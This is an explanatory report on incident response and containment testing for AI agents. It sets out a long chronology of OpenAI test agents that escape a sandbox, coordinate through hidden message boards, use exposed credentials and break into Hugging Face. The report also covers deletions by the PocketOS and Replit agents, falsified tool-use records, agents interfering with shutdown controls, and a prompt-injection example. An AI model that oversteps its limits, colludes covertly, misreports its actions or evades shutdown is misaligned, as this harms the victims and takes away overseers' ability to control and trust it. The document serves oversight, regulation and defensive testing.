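# Incident response and containment testing for AI agents: what regulators and investigators expect organisations to have tested

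## What an agent incident is and what must exist beforehand

An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions through software tools, over many steps, with limited human approval. Companies use agents to write and run code, handle mail, fill in web forms and keep records. When an agent does damage, the organisation using it has to explain itself to customers and insurers, and possibly to a regulator or a court. Most of what it needs for that explanation has to exist before the incident: a record of what the agent was allowed to do, the name of whoever approved its use, a way to stop the agent, and a response plan that someone has tested.

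There may be no time to produce any of this once an incident begins. In April 2026 a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the live database and every backup of PocketOS, a rental management platform. The agent had misread a routine task, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), and the outage lasted 30 hours.

### How an agent acts

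A hypothetical retailer uses an agent to update its customer records. The agent's model is the AI system that reads and writes text. Its harness is the software that passes the model tasks, tools and results. Its tools are the operations available to the model, which here are reading the shared mailbox, looking up a customer, changing a record and sending a confirmation. The tools use credentials, in this case one login to the customer database and another to the mail system, which both belong to the agent and not to any member of staff.

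A customer emails to say she has moved. The harness gives the model her message, the company's standing instructions and the list of tools. The model outputs a short text request for the lookup tool, with her email address as the search term. The harness runs the search under the agent's login and returns the record. The model then outputs a request to change the address field, receives a result showing that the change succeeded, and outputs a request to send a confirmation email. The loop runs three or four times for one customer, but it might run hundreds of times for a long job, and nobody looks at the steps in between.

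The model only produces text. Its effect on the database depends on which tools the harness offers and what the login behind them permits. If the IT department gave the agent the same rights as a customer service clerk, the login could also edit bank details, merge duplicate records and delete customers, none of which the task requires. *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, makes the general point that an account can have permission to use a tool while the task does not authorise every use of it. Many problems with agents arise from actions that the login permits but the task does not authorise.

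Responsibility for these parts usually lies with more than one organisation. The developer builds the model, the deployer puts an agent to use, and the evaluator tests it. In the PocketOS incident, Anthropic had developed the model, Claude Opus 4.6, and PocketOS had deployed the agent, which ran in Cursor, a third company's coding tool. One organisation can hold several roles, as when an AI laboratory runs its own agents on its own systems. Dividing the roles also divides the evidence after an incident. Where a vendor hosts the agent, the vendor has the record of what the model requested, while the deployer has the logs of what those requests did to its systems, as the chief operating officer of the security firm Mitiga points out in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*.

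### Control incidents and near-misses

On 16 October 2026 three US agencies gave one kind of agent failure a name. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued ten voluntary practices jointly with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA). The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. They define a "control incident" as an occurrence in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The measures in question are those that set the scope of the task or secure human oversight, and they may be explicit or implicit. (The agencies write "SI control incident", since the Trump administration has renamed AI "super intelligence".)

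At the retailer, a customer complains that she has two accounts. The agent merges them, notices several thousand other records that look like duplicates, and deletes those too. Nobody asked it to delete the other records, but its login allowed it to. This would be a control incident, whereas mistyping her postcode would be an ordinary error within the agent's task. The definition does not depend on what the agent was "trying" to do. This helps investigators, who can establish an action from logs far more easily than a motive.

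A limit can be implicit and still count, so the label would still apply to the retailer even if no instruction forbade mass deletion. However, the retailer would find it harder to prove where an unwritten limit lay. The breach does not have to involve hacking. The National Law Review lists the agencies' non-cyber examples, which include moving physical machinery in unauthorised ways, contacting outside parties without permission and making unauthorised payments.

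The same document defines a near-miss as an event that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. If the retailer's agent had requested the mass deletion and the database had rejected it, that would probably qualify.

People also use "near miss" more loosely, for any event without damage, so the same event can be classified differently under the two usages. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, ran agents through a cybersecurity exercise with internet access and some safeguards switched off. In 10 of 122 runs the agents took unauthorised actions in the real world. One tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press the maintainer, who refused. Eurasia Review treats the episode as a near miss because no known harm followed. Under the agencies'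 wording it looks more like a control incident, since the agents acted outside their task and the definition doesn't require harm. By this standard, a deployer that files every harmless event as a near miss will under-report incidents.

### Why the usual definition of a security incident fits badly

In an ordinary cybersecurity incident, somebody attacks a system or the information on it. In a control incident, the AI system is the source rather than the target. Two NIST officials, Raunak and Cihon (2026), had drawn much the same distinction in May in *AI Incident Management*, separating incidents with "AI as the object" of an attack from those with "AI as the subject", where its use or failure causes harm. Their working definition of an attack on AI requires somebody to jeopardise a system "without lawful authority", but the retailer had issued its agent a valid login. According to the Technology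 Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST in March 2026 that the definitions in federal information security law and in NIST's own incident response guide do not fit an authorised agent that causes harm.

Security staff look for an intruder, but an agent incident doesn't have one. The activity comes from a known account doing roughly its usual work. Cutting one machine off from the network, a standard first step, may also fail. Participants in a NIST workshop in May pointed out that an agent with several tools and connected services can carry on elsewhere, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

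The two categories can overlap. When OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the event was a control incident for OpenAI and an intrusion for Hugging Face. Ordinary cybersecurity procedures still apply for the organisation whose systems are broken into.

### Instructions from an attacker

Suppose instead that an email to the retailer contains white text on a white background, telling the agent to send the whole customer list to an outside address. The agent reads the email and complies. This is prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material that an agent will read. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives leaked private information and unauthorised purchases as typical results.

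Under the October definition, this is not a control incident, because an attacker directed the action. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that an action is uninstructed only if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed it. The exclusion is sensible because attacks need a different investigation from uninstructed actions. Investigators who suspect injection want to know who planted the text and where else they planted it. Once they have ruled injection out, they examine the task, the permissions and the model's own behaviour, and ask whether similar agents have done the same thing.

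Deployers can't plan their response around this distinction because they learn the cause too late. At the retailer, the first alert shows only that the agent's account is exporting thousands of records. Staff will learn the cause from the logs hours or days later, but they have to stop the export before then. The customers lose the same data whatever the cause. In TechRadar, Mitiga's executive calls the exclusion a blind spot, and although his firm sells security services, he seems right about deployers. The agencies' own earlier advice did not depend on cause. On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026) and partner agencies in five countries released guidance on adopting agents. In a passage that the newsletter TinyFish quotes, they tell organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

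Preparing only for attackers is the opposite mistake. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, collected 253 reported agent incidents and found 72 with real-world harm. Of those 72, 62 involved no attacker. The agent did what its task required and ran into an ordinary hazard, such as a test database that was also the live one. The team then rebuilt 96 incidents offline and paired each with a copy that was identical except that it lacked the suspected hazard. Five current models repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard present, and in at most 1% without it. The rebuilds are based on public reports rather than the companies' logs, so they cannot prove what happened in any one case. They do suggest that much of the danger comes from the environment a deployer sets up, which a filter that searches for planted instructions would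 not detect.

### How many incidents there have been

Nobody has a reliable total of agent incidents. ITWeb reported on 5 October 2026 that the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database had recorded 30 incidents since 2022. They include deleted files and databases, intrusions, financial transactions and agents that interfered with their own shutdown controls.

Other lists are longer, largely because their inclusion criteria are broader. The security company Manifold had 59 cases on 30 October, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. According to Mynavi News' *AIエージェントのセキュリティ事案354件、実被害は127件* (2026), the Orca AI Incident Archive held 354 records on 23 September, but these cover research and policy news as well as accidents, and only 127 involve confirmed harm. The archive's compilers labelled 45 records as indirect prompt injection and 25 as runaway agents.

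Thirty is best read as a minimum. Companies in Manifold's list took a median of 70 days to disclose an incident, so any count made in October misses many incidents from late summer. The evaluation group METR warns in *Documented AI Agent Incidents* that it cannot rule out much more severe cases that companies never reported or never caught. Digital Trends' *AI giants are probing ‘tens of thousands’ of security incidents* relays an Axios report, based on unnamed sources, that a vastly larger number are under investigation. Wang and colleagues had to correct 76 of their 253 public records, so the records also need checking. None of these totals gives an incident rate without a figure for how many agents are in use.

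### Four things to have in place

After an incident, investigators and customers will have fairly predictable questions. Each of the four items below exists to answer one of them.

| What must exist | The question it answers | At the invented retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Permission record | What did the agent have permission to do, who granted it, and until when? | It may change addresses and phone numbers, one customer per request. It may not delete records or touch bank details. |
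| Deployment approval | Who agreed that the agent could start, and on what conditions? | The operations director signs for one version of the model and harness, after seeing the test results. |
| Containment protocol | What limited the agent's reach, and how could staff halt it? | A database login restricted to the permitted fields, a list of permitted outside addresses, and steps for revoking the login. |
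| Incident response plan | Who had to do what, and had they practised? | The duty manager may stop the agent without asking anyone. Named people save the logs, call the vendor and tell customers. |

The October practices cover all four in substance. The agencies want operators to define each agent's boundary and scope of action, start or resume work only when senior leadership is satisfied with the risk, build ways to quickly block or end an agent's activity, and hold drills.

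The items depend on one another more than the table suggests. A permission record that forbids deletion offers little protection if the login allows it. A working stop mechanism won't help on a Saturday night if the only person on shift believes they need a director's consent to use it.

### Written, installed, tested

A control can exist only in a policy document, in the running system without proof that it works, or in the running system with that proof. Organisations easily mistake one of these states for another.

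In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to make changes. The user had repeatedly told the agent in writing to change nothing without permission. But the agent held credentials for the live database, and nothing in the system enforced the instruction. When Wang and colleagues rebuilt the incident, current models wiped the live data in about half of the sessions. No data was lost in the 15 comparison sessions, where the software tests used a temporary database instead. Across their replications, restating a rule to the agent did not prevent most of the harm. George Spafford, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, similarly says in ITWeb that company policies cannot physically stop an agent.

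Organisations can be wrong about the controls they have installed. In 2026 the evaluator Irregular ran a security test of an OpenAI model in a supposedly isolated environment. The model's instructions said it had no internet access, but it did, and it broke into a real website because the exercise's fictional target shared its name with a real domain. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* notes that contracts for such tests assume the environment behaves the way both parties think it does. A quick attempt to reach an outside address from inside the environment before the exercise began would have exposed the error.

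The retailer's written control is the sentence in the permission record that forbids deletions, and its installed control is a database login without the right to delete. To test the login, an engineer signs in with the agent's own credentials on a copy of the database, tries to delete a customer and change a bank account number, and keeps the dated log of both refusals. The log is evidence only about that login as it was configured that day. If the test takes place in February and the IT department widens the login's permissions in March to fix an unrelated problem, the result no longer applies. The entry therefore has to identify the exact configuration tested, and the retailer has to repeat the test after the change.

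## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident: warnings, decisions and delays

Between 10 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's production systems without being instructed to. OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents only on 20 July, a week after it had ended. The weeks before the intrusion are the instructive part for other organisations, because OpenAI's staff had seen agents get past their limits in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July, and the company still restarted its tests on 7 July.

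The agents were working on ExploitGym, 898 tasks that test whether a model can exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran them in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software packages from Artifactory, a storage service that OpenAI hosted internally. Many of them shared one login to it. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but any of them could leave a file in Artifactory for others to find. Some of the tasks appear to be impossible. No model has ever solved 198 of the 898, and agents stuck on such tasks tended to look for other ways to pass.

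Three accounts supply most of the chronology. On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report, which is the fullest account of the company's internal decisions. On the same day Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, described what the agents had done, working from data that OpenAI gave them. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, another AI safety research group. Hugging Face had published its own reconstruction in July. (All times are in UTC.)

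### May: notes between agents, and internet access

On 12 May an agent in a training run left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload a file it needed but could not reach. OpenAI counts this as the first entry on what became a message board. By the next day other agents were finding notes and adding their own.

The misuse of the server began a little earlier, though OpenAI's accounts differ on when. The event table in its report starts on 20 April, when an agent first wrote a file there. *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (Forlini, 2026) reports that, at the Black Hat security conference in early August, OpenAI staff had traced the misuse's origins to 7 May.

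By 26 May agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. Around the same time an internal team saw both the message board and the disallowed internet access. OpenAI does not name the team or describe any response. The agents had crossed a network boundary, so security staff should have been involved as well as researchers. The researchers might have dismissed the behaviour as reward hacking, in which models find unintended ways to score well, because this happens often in training and OpenAI patches such cases constantly.

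The agents had also begun to use other people's Hugging Face credentials, which they found exposed online. OpenAI dates the first use to 13 May. An independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, later found that agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts that month and sent unusually formatted files to Hugging Face's servers. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, researchers who reviewed the evidence thought the agents appeared to be probing for a way in, but saw no sign of a breach. OpenAI replied that it had disclosed the 13 May event and had privately told Hugging Face about the new findings.

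Months before the intrusion, two employees also warned top executives by email that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests, according to *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026). The executives replied that testing had to move quickly so that the models could come out on time. The employees spoke anonymously, but the reporters saw the messages. As the article describes them, the emails concerned monitoring in general and not the message board, so they don't establish that any executive knew about the agents' notes.

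### 27 June: the decision not to stop

On the evening of 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run exploited another flaw in Artifactory, gained administrator rights over it and created two administrator accounts. The next day a security monitoring tool alerted staff to a port sweep, a systematic check of which services on a network will answer. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and worked out that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route into the rest of the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run.

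OpenAI gives no reason for the advice. The most likely defence is that ExploitGym agents are supposed to attack software, so an alert about hacking could look like the test working as designed. However, Artifactory was not one of their assigned targets, and the responders knew that agents were using it to move through the network. Stopping the run would also have been less disruptive than halting a live service, since no customer depended on it.

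It isn't clear whether the responders knew that the agents had held administrator rights since the previous evening, or whether they checked. On 29 June, agents first ran their own code on the server, through a plug-in they had installed. They kept their access until the server failed on 4 July.

### 5 to 7 July: the repair and the restart

The failure occurred because the agents' heavy use overwhelmed Artifactory. Responders opened a security incident on 5 July. In the main text of its report, OpenAI credits the discovery of the compromise to an alert from its monitoring systems, but according to the event table, responders noticed unusual activity while recovering the server. An investigator would want to know which account is right, since in the second, the compromise was discovered partly because the agents had crashed the service.

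This time the responders found the unauthorised accounts and the plug-ins. They took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. They had a rebuilt server running within six hours of opening the incident, without the shared login and with the vulnerable routes blocked. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory, on 6 July. The cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

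The repair left the intruders, OpenAI's own models, unchanged, though it would have been a quick and competent response to a human intruder. Some of the models had trained during the weeks when the message board and internet access were available. In *What Happened*, the newsletter writer thezvi's main criticism of the July response is that OpenAI patched one exploit and went on training the same models. OpenAI's later findings support this criticism. When the company reviewed one of the training runs behind the main model, it found that out-of-bounds probing had increased during the run and that the model had sometimes been rewarded for it.

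OpenAI also says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board at this point, or did not understand what it meant. A team had seen it in May and the on-call staff had identified it on 27 June, but the people assessing the repair did not have this information.

Wijk and colleagues write that OpenAI "gave approval" to restart on 7 July, but do not say who gave it. Employees told Frenkel and colleagues that Greg Brockman, the company's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day security decisions, but the article does not connect either man to this decision. OpenAI does not describe checking, before the restart, whether agents could still get out by another route. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server had failed on 6 July. The first agents in Wijk and colleagues' data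 started at about 21:00 on 7 July, and by 00:06 on 8 July agents were on the public internet again.

### 8 to 13 July: the second message board and the intrusion

Agents soon built a new message board, this time by writing messages in folder names. OpenAI dates this board to 16:01 on 8 July. Wijk and colleagues put the first message on the main board at about 23:00, and mention a smaller board in use by 17:00. These times may be compatible, because the agent that started the main board had spent about seven hours creating test folders before it used one to ask for help.

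By 13 July roughly 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents established on the board when the attack began, over 90% took part. Many recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. Wijk and colleagues searched for agents that tried to warn a human and found none, although between three and six briefly considered it, so an organisation can't count on one agent to report another.

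The intrusion unfolded over four days:

- On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the board.
- On 11 July agents got a Hugging Face server to disclose internal data, and about eleven hours later they were running their own commands on it.
- On 12 July they held administrator-level access to parts of the company's infrastructure.
- On 13 July they copied source code, and Hugging Face shut them out.

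OpenAI says agents ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The only customer content they reached was ExploitGym solutions in five datasets, according to Shivam in *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face*.

Hugging Face's chronology starts earlier, at 02:28 on 9 July, and covers about 17,600 actions. It includes the agents' activity on an outside computing service, where they had taken over a customer's workspace and used it as a base. OpenAI says agents first ran code in that workspace at 08:30, six hours later, so the earliest actions may have been unsuccessful attempts. Both companies date the break-in to 11 July. That was the busiest day, with 7,677 recorded actions, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

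The accounts also differ on motive. Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted the test's solutions so they could cheat, according to a summary quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI's explanation is similar. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. Many agents already had a way to produce the answers, but they expected a second check on how they had obtained them. OpenAI had never switched on such a check. Hugging Face's inference from its own logs was sensible, but those logs could not show what the agents expected to do with the material they took.

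At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at once for reasons that remain unexplained. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended the runs, but OpenAI's event table has no entry for it. A staff member may have ended them, perhaps without knowing that this interrupted the intrusion. If a routine automatic limit ended them instead, it did more to slow the attack than anything the security team had done by then.

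### 16 to 20 July: detection and attribution

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company had identified the attacker as an autonomous agent system and reported the matter to law enforcement, but did not know which model was responsible. OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to find out whether the breach had affected its data.

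That date comes from OpenAI's report. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), a summary of OpenAI's August conference talk, lists the enquiry under 16 July. Reuters had earlier reported that the companies did not communicate until around 20 July, according to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*. Whichever date is correct, OpenAI either first approached Hugging Face as a possible victim or did not approach it for several days.

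At 12:03 on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual account activity around Artifactory. Responders linked it to ExploitGym, though not yet to Hugging Face, and began stopping the active runs at 17:37. In the five and a half hours after the alert, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. They also took full control of a machine outside their container and created an administrator account.

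OpenAI has not said when a person first looked at the alert. It arrived just after five on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, where the company is based. The 27 June alert came on a Saturday and the 5 July discovery on another Sunday, so the weekend rota is worth examining.

On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside account. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials after its own breach. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server during its investigation. OpenAI could attribute the intrusion that day largely because Hugging Face had kept good records. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.

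### The staged shutdown and the remedies

The models kept running after OpenAI stopped the test. On 20 July OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running, cut off outbound network access for the research environment and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By 23 July staff reported that every workload using the main model's family was shut down. But OpenAI says all training and use of the main model ended on 25 July, and on 29 July it found and shut down another version from the same family. The most likely explanation is that nobody had a complete list of where the models were running.

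Time to contain means the time from an agent's first out-of-bounds action until it can have no further effect. OpenAI began stopping the runs nearly eight weeks after the internet access of 26 May and almost twelve days after the renewed access of 8 July. A company that counted from the alert of 19 July could instead report five and a half hours.

OpenAI's remedies cover the network, monitoring, training and incident response. High-risk agents must now run inside stronger sandboxes with two independent layers of network control. The company has extended its automated monitoring of models' written reasoning to training and testing, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity appearing. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

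Other measures were still in development when the report came out. They include tools for halting every test of a given type across the company, and a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds to the alert. A new protocol is meant to specify who may pause an activity, isolate systems and approve their return to service. OpenAI also plans to have its own models regularly attack its research environment to test whether the controls hold. It plans to set thresholds for intervening when a model misbehaves during a training run.

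OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be right, but a faster alert would not have changed the outcome on 27 June, when staff received an alert, understood much of it and let the run continue. The new rule about pausing would have mattered more, because the responders had confirmed that the activity was real and OpenAI would have expected them to pause it.

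### What METR and Redwood did not examine

The outside investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but stayed for six. They reviewed about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which they estimate cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main board. In at least 96 transcripts, agents had falsified records of tool use, apparently always as small experiments. The team relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read the material, and could not rule out that it had misled them.

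The team's remit was narrow. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all of the evidence dated from 7 July or later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July, which is closer to what the team studied. They did not examine the earlier incidents in training or the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. Their remit excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards, the extent of the security compromise, OpenAI's investigation and its planned remedies. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the team says the report notes any redaction important to their conclusions.

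They saw only one transcript from before the 6 July rebuild, and relied on OpenAI's assurance that they had missed nothing critical between 26 June and that date. The rebuilt server started without the old messages, but OpenAI says it preserved the old server's storage, so an investigator with legal powers could ask for it.

Outsiders have therefore closely examined one week of the agents' conduct, but not the decisions of OpenAI's staff. It remains unknown whom the team in May told, why the on-call staff advised against stopping on 27 June, and what the person who approved the restart knew about either. OpenAI writes that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. Judging whether they should have done so at the time requires records that OpenAI has not published.

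| Decision | Who made it, according to OpenAI | Record that would show whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Late May: training and testing continue after agents reach the internet | OpenAI mentions a team that saw the activity, but no decision-maker | The team's messages and any incident ticket, showing whom it told and how serious it thought the breach was |
| 27 June: the run continues | On-call response staff | The alert ticket with the reasons for the advice, and logs showing whether anyone checked for administrator access |
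| 5–6 July: staff repair the server and leave the models unchanged | Incident responders carried out the repair | The incident review, showing whether anyone connected it with the sightings in May and June |
| 7 July: tests resume | Nobody named | The approval, with the problems still open and the results of any escape test on the rebuilt server |
| 17 July: OpenAI asks Hugging Face about its own data | Nobody named | The enquiry, and any search of OpenAI's own traffic to Hugging Face |
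| 19 July: responders begin stopping runs at 17:37 | Incident responders | Paging logs, the weekend rota and the responders' messages after 12:03 |
| 23 July: staff report the model family shut down | Nobody named | A list of every running copy, with proof that each had stopped |

Some of these records may still become public, because Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI and other states have asked it to preserve documents (Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*).

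## Which laws and guidance apply, and to whom

Alabama's subpoena can only reach records that OpenAI made and kept. Whether a company had to create such records depends on what it does with AI and where it does business. Most AI-specific duties related to incidents that are in force in December 2026 apply to a small number of very large developers. A company that only deploys an agent, like the hypothetical retailer, has its firmest duties under older laws on data protection, network security and financial resilience, whose drafters did not have agents in mind.

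Expectations about agents come from binding law, voluntary commitments, government guidance and bills that may not pass. The voluntary documents contain most of the practical detail. They carry no penalties of their own, but a court may use them to judge whether an organisation took reasonable care.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers, which develop an AI system or market it under their own name, and on deployers, which use one in their work. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the parts most relevant to incident response and containment testing.

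Those parts apply only to "high-risk" systems, a label that depends mainly on what a system is for. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists the main areas, including recruitment, credit scoring, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. The retailer's address-changing agent would fall outside these areas, but it would probably be covered if the retailer used it to rank job applicants.

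Four articles contain the main duties for high-risk systems:

- Article 12 requires a system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime.
- Article 14 requires the provider to build the system so that a person can oversee it, override it and halt it safely through a "stop" button or similar procedure.
- Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it. The deployer must also keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a serious risk.
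- Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents, such as a death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights.

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to test a high-risk system before it goes on the market, to show that it meets the Act's design requirements, including the means of halting it. The Act doesn't require the deployer to test the stop button in its own environment. This is a gap for agents, because stopping the provider's process may leave the deployer's database login active. The Act also doesn't require a permission record for each agent or approval by a named person at the deployer.

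Under *Article 113* as amended, most of the Act applies from 2 August 2026, but the sections containing Articles 9, 12, 14 and 26 apply later. Those sections apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed above, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. The Legal 500 points out that these dates are fixed, so companies should not count on a further extension if technical standards arrive late. The rules do not cover a system already on the market before the relevant date unless its design changes significantly. Replacing the model inside an agent may well count as such a change.

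Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026 because it is in a different chapter from the postponed rules. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed, so the most natural reading is that nobody has to report under Article 73 until December 2027. The European Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template in 2025, when it still expected the duty to start in August 2026.

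Deployers should still prepare for it. According to Freshfields, a deployer that discovers a serious incident must tell the provider immediately, and if the provider does not answer within 24 hours, the provider's reporting duty passes to the deployer. If a vendor has no staffed incident line, its customer could therefore have to report on a model that the customer has never been able to inspect.

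Some duties already apply. Providers must tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, and Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that this duty covers any organisation with a chatbot under its own brand. Providers and deployers must also take steps to develop their staff's AI literacy. Complying with these duties does not produce any of the four records.

Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate any that pose "systemic risk", including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. Developers must also report serious incidents without undue delay, and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. Adversarial testing of a model can show what an agent might attempt, but it provides little evidence of whether a particular harness would contain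 the agent.

The Act exempts AI developed and used solely for scientific research, and Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), retains that exemption. Article 2 also exempts testing before a system reaches the market, unless the test takes place in real-world conditions. OpenAI's agents were in a laboratory test until they reached the internet, and no regulator has yet had to decide whether an escape of that kind ends the exemption.

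### State laws on frontier developers

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers developers of frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties and must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the developer decides whether to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house, and how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. It must also cover the risk that a model used internally gets around oversight. These items resemble a deployment approval and an incident response plan, but they describe general company policy, not a particular agent.

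SB 53 does not require anyone to rehearse incident response or test the stop mechanism. It does require developers to follow their own published frameworks, so a developer that commits to an annual shutdown drill and then skips it risks a penalty of up to $1 million. This also gives cautious developers a reason to leave the commitment out.

The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to subvert controls counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face intrusion fits this definition poorly. It caused no known injury, so a duty to report it would have to rest on the deception clause, and lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether the agents' conduct met that clause.

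New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows SB 53, requiring developers to publish safety frameworks but not to run drills. Developers will have to report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days under SB 53. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), Illinois has gone further by requiring safety audits, and California has passed laws creating a process for validating AI auditors. An audit tests the controls only if the auditor operates them as well as reading about them.

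### Banks, infrastructure and personal data

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) sets the strictest testing duties. It has applied to banks, insurers, investment firms and most other financial companies since 17 January 2025. DORA does not mention agents, but it covers all of these companies' information technology, including any agent they connect to their systems.

DORA comes close to requiring all four records. Under Article 9, a financial firm must limit access to what approved functions need, and must record, test and approve every change to its systems. It must design its network so that staff can cut connections instantly. Under Article 11, the firm must have response and recovery plans and test them at least once a year, and again after substantive changes to systems that support critical functions. The largest firms must have testers attack their live systems, normally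 every three years. Very small firms have lighter duties.

A bank could pass all these tests without ever stopping an agent. DORA's prescribed scenarios include cyberattacks and switching to backup systems, but not an agent misusing a valid login. The bank would have to add that scenario itself, and its duty to test changes is a good reason to do so.

NIS2, the EU's directive on network security, applies more widely, mainly to medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, health and digital infrastructure. Member states had to pass national laws implementing it by October 2024, and some were late. Management must approve the organisation's security measures, which must include access control, incident handling, backups and procedures for assessing whether the measures work. A more specific implementing regulation from 2024 requires cloud providers, data centres,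 online marketplaces and some other digital businesses to test their incident-handling roles and procedures at planned intervals and after significant incidents.

DORA and NIS2 probably don't apply to a retailer that sells only its own goods, but the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does if the retailer handles the data of people in the EU. Article 32 requires security measures that suit the risk, including, where appropriate, a process for regularly testing whether they work. The retailer's test of its agent's database login would count. Of these rules, Article 32 comes closest to requiring containment tests from an ordinary deployer, though it doesn't say how often to test and covers only personal data.

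These older laws also avoid a problem with the American definitions. NIS2 defines an incident by its effect on data or services, whoever caused it, and the GDPR's definition of a personal data breach includes accidental loss and destruction. If the retailer's agent deleted several thousand customer records while using a valid login, the retailer could treat the event as a breach without finding an attacker.

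### Reporting deadlines

The deadlines range from four hours to 15 days, and several can apply to the same event.

| Rule | Who reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | Financial firms, for major incidents | 4 hours after classifying the incident as major, and within 24 hours of learning of it; an update 72 hours after the first notice; a final report a month after the update |
| NIS2 | Covered organisations, for significant incidents | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, final report a month after that notice |
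| GDPR | Organisations responsible for the personal data | 72 hours where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Frontier developers | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred |
| SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
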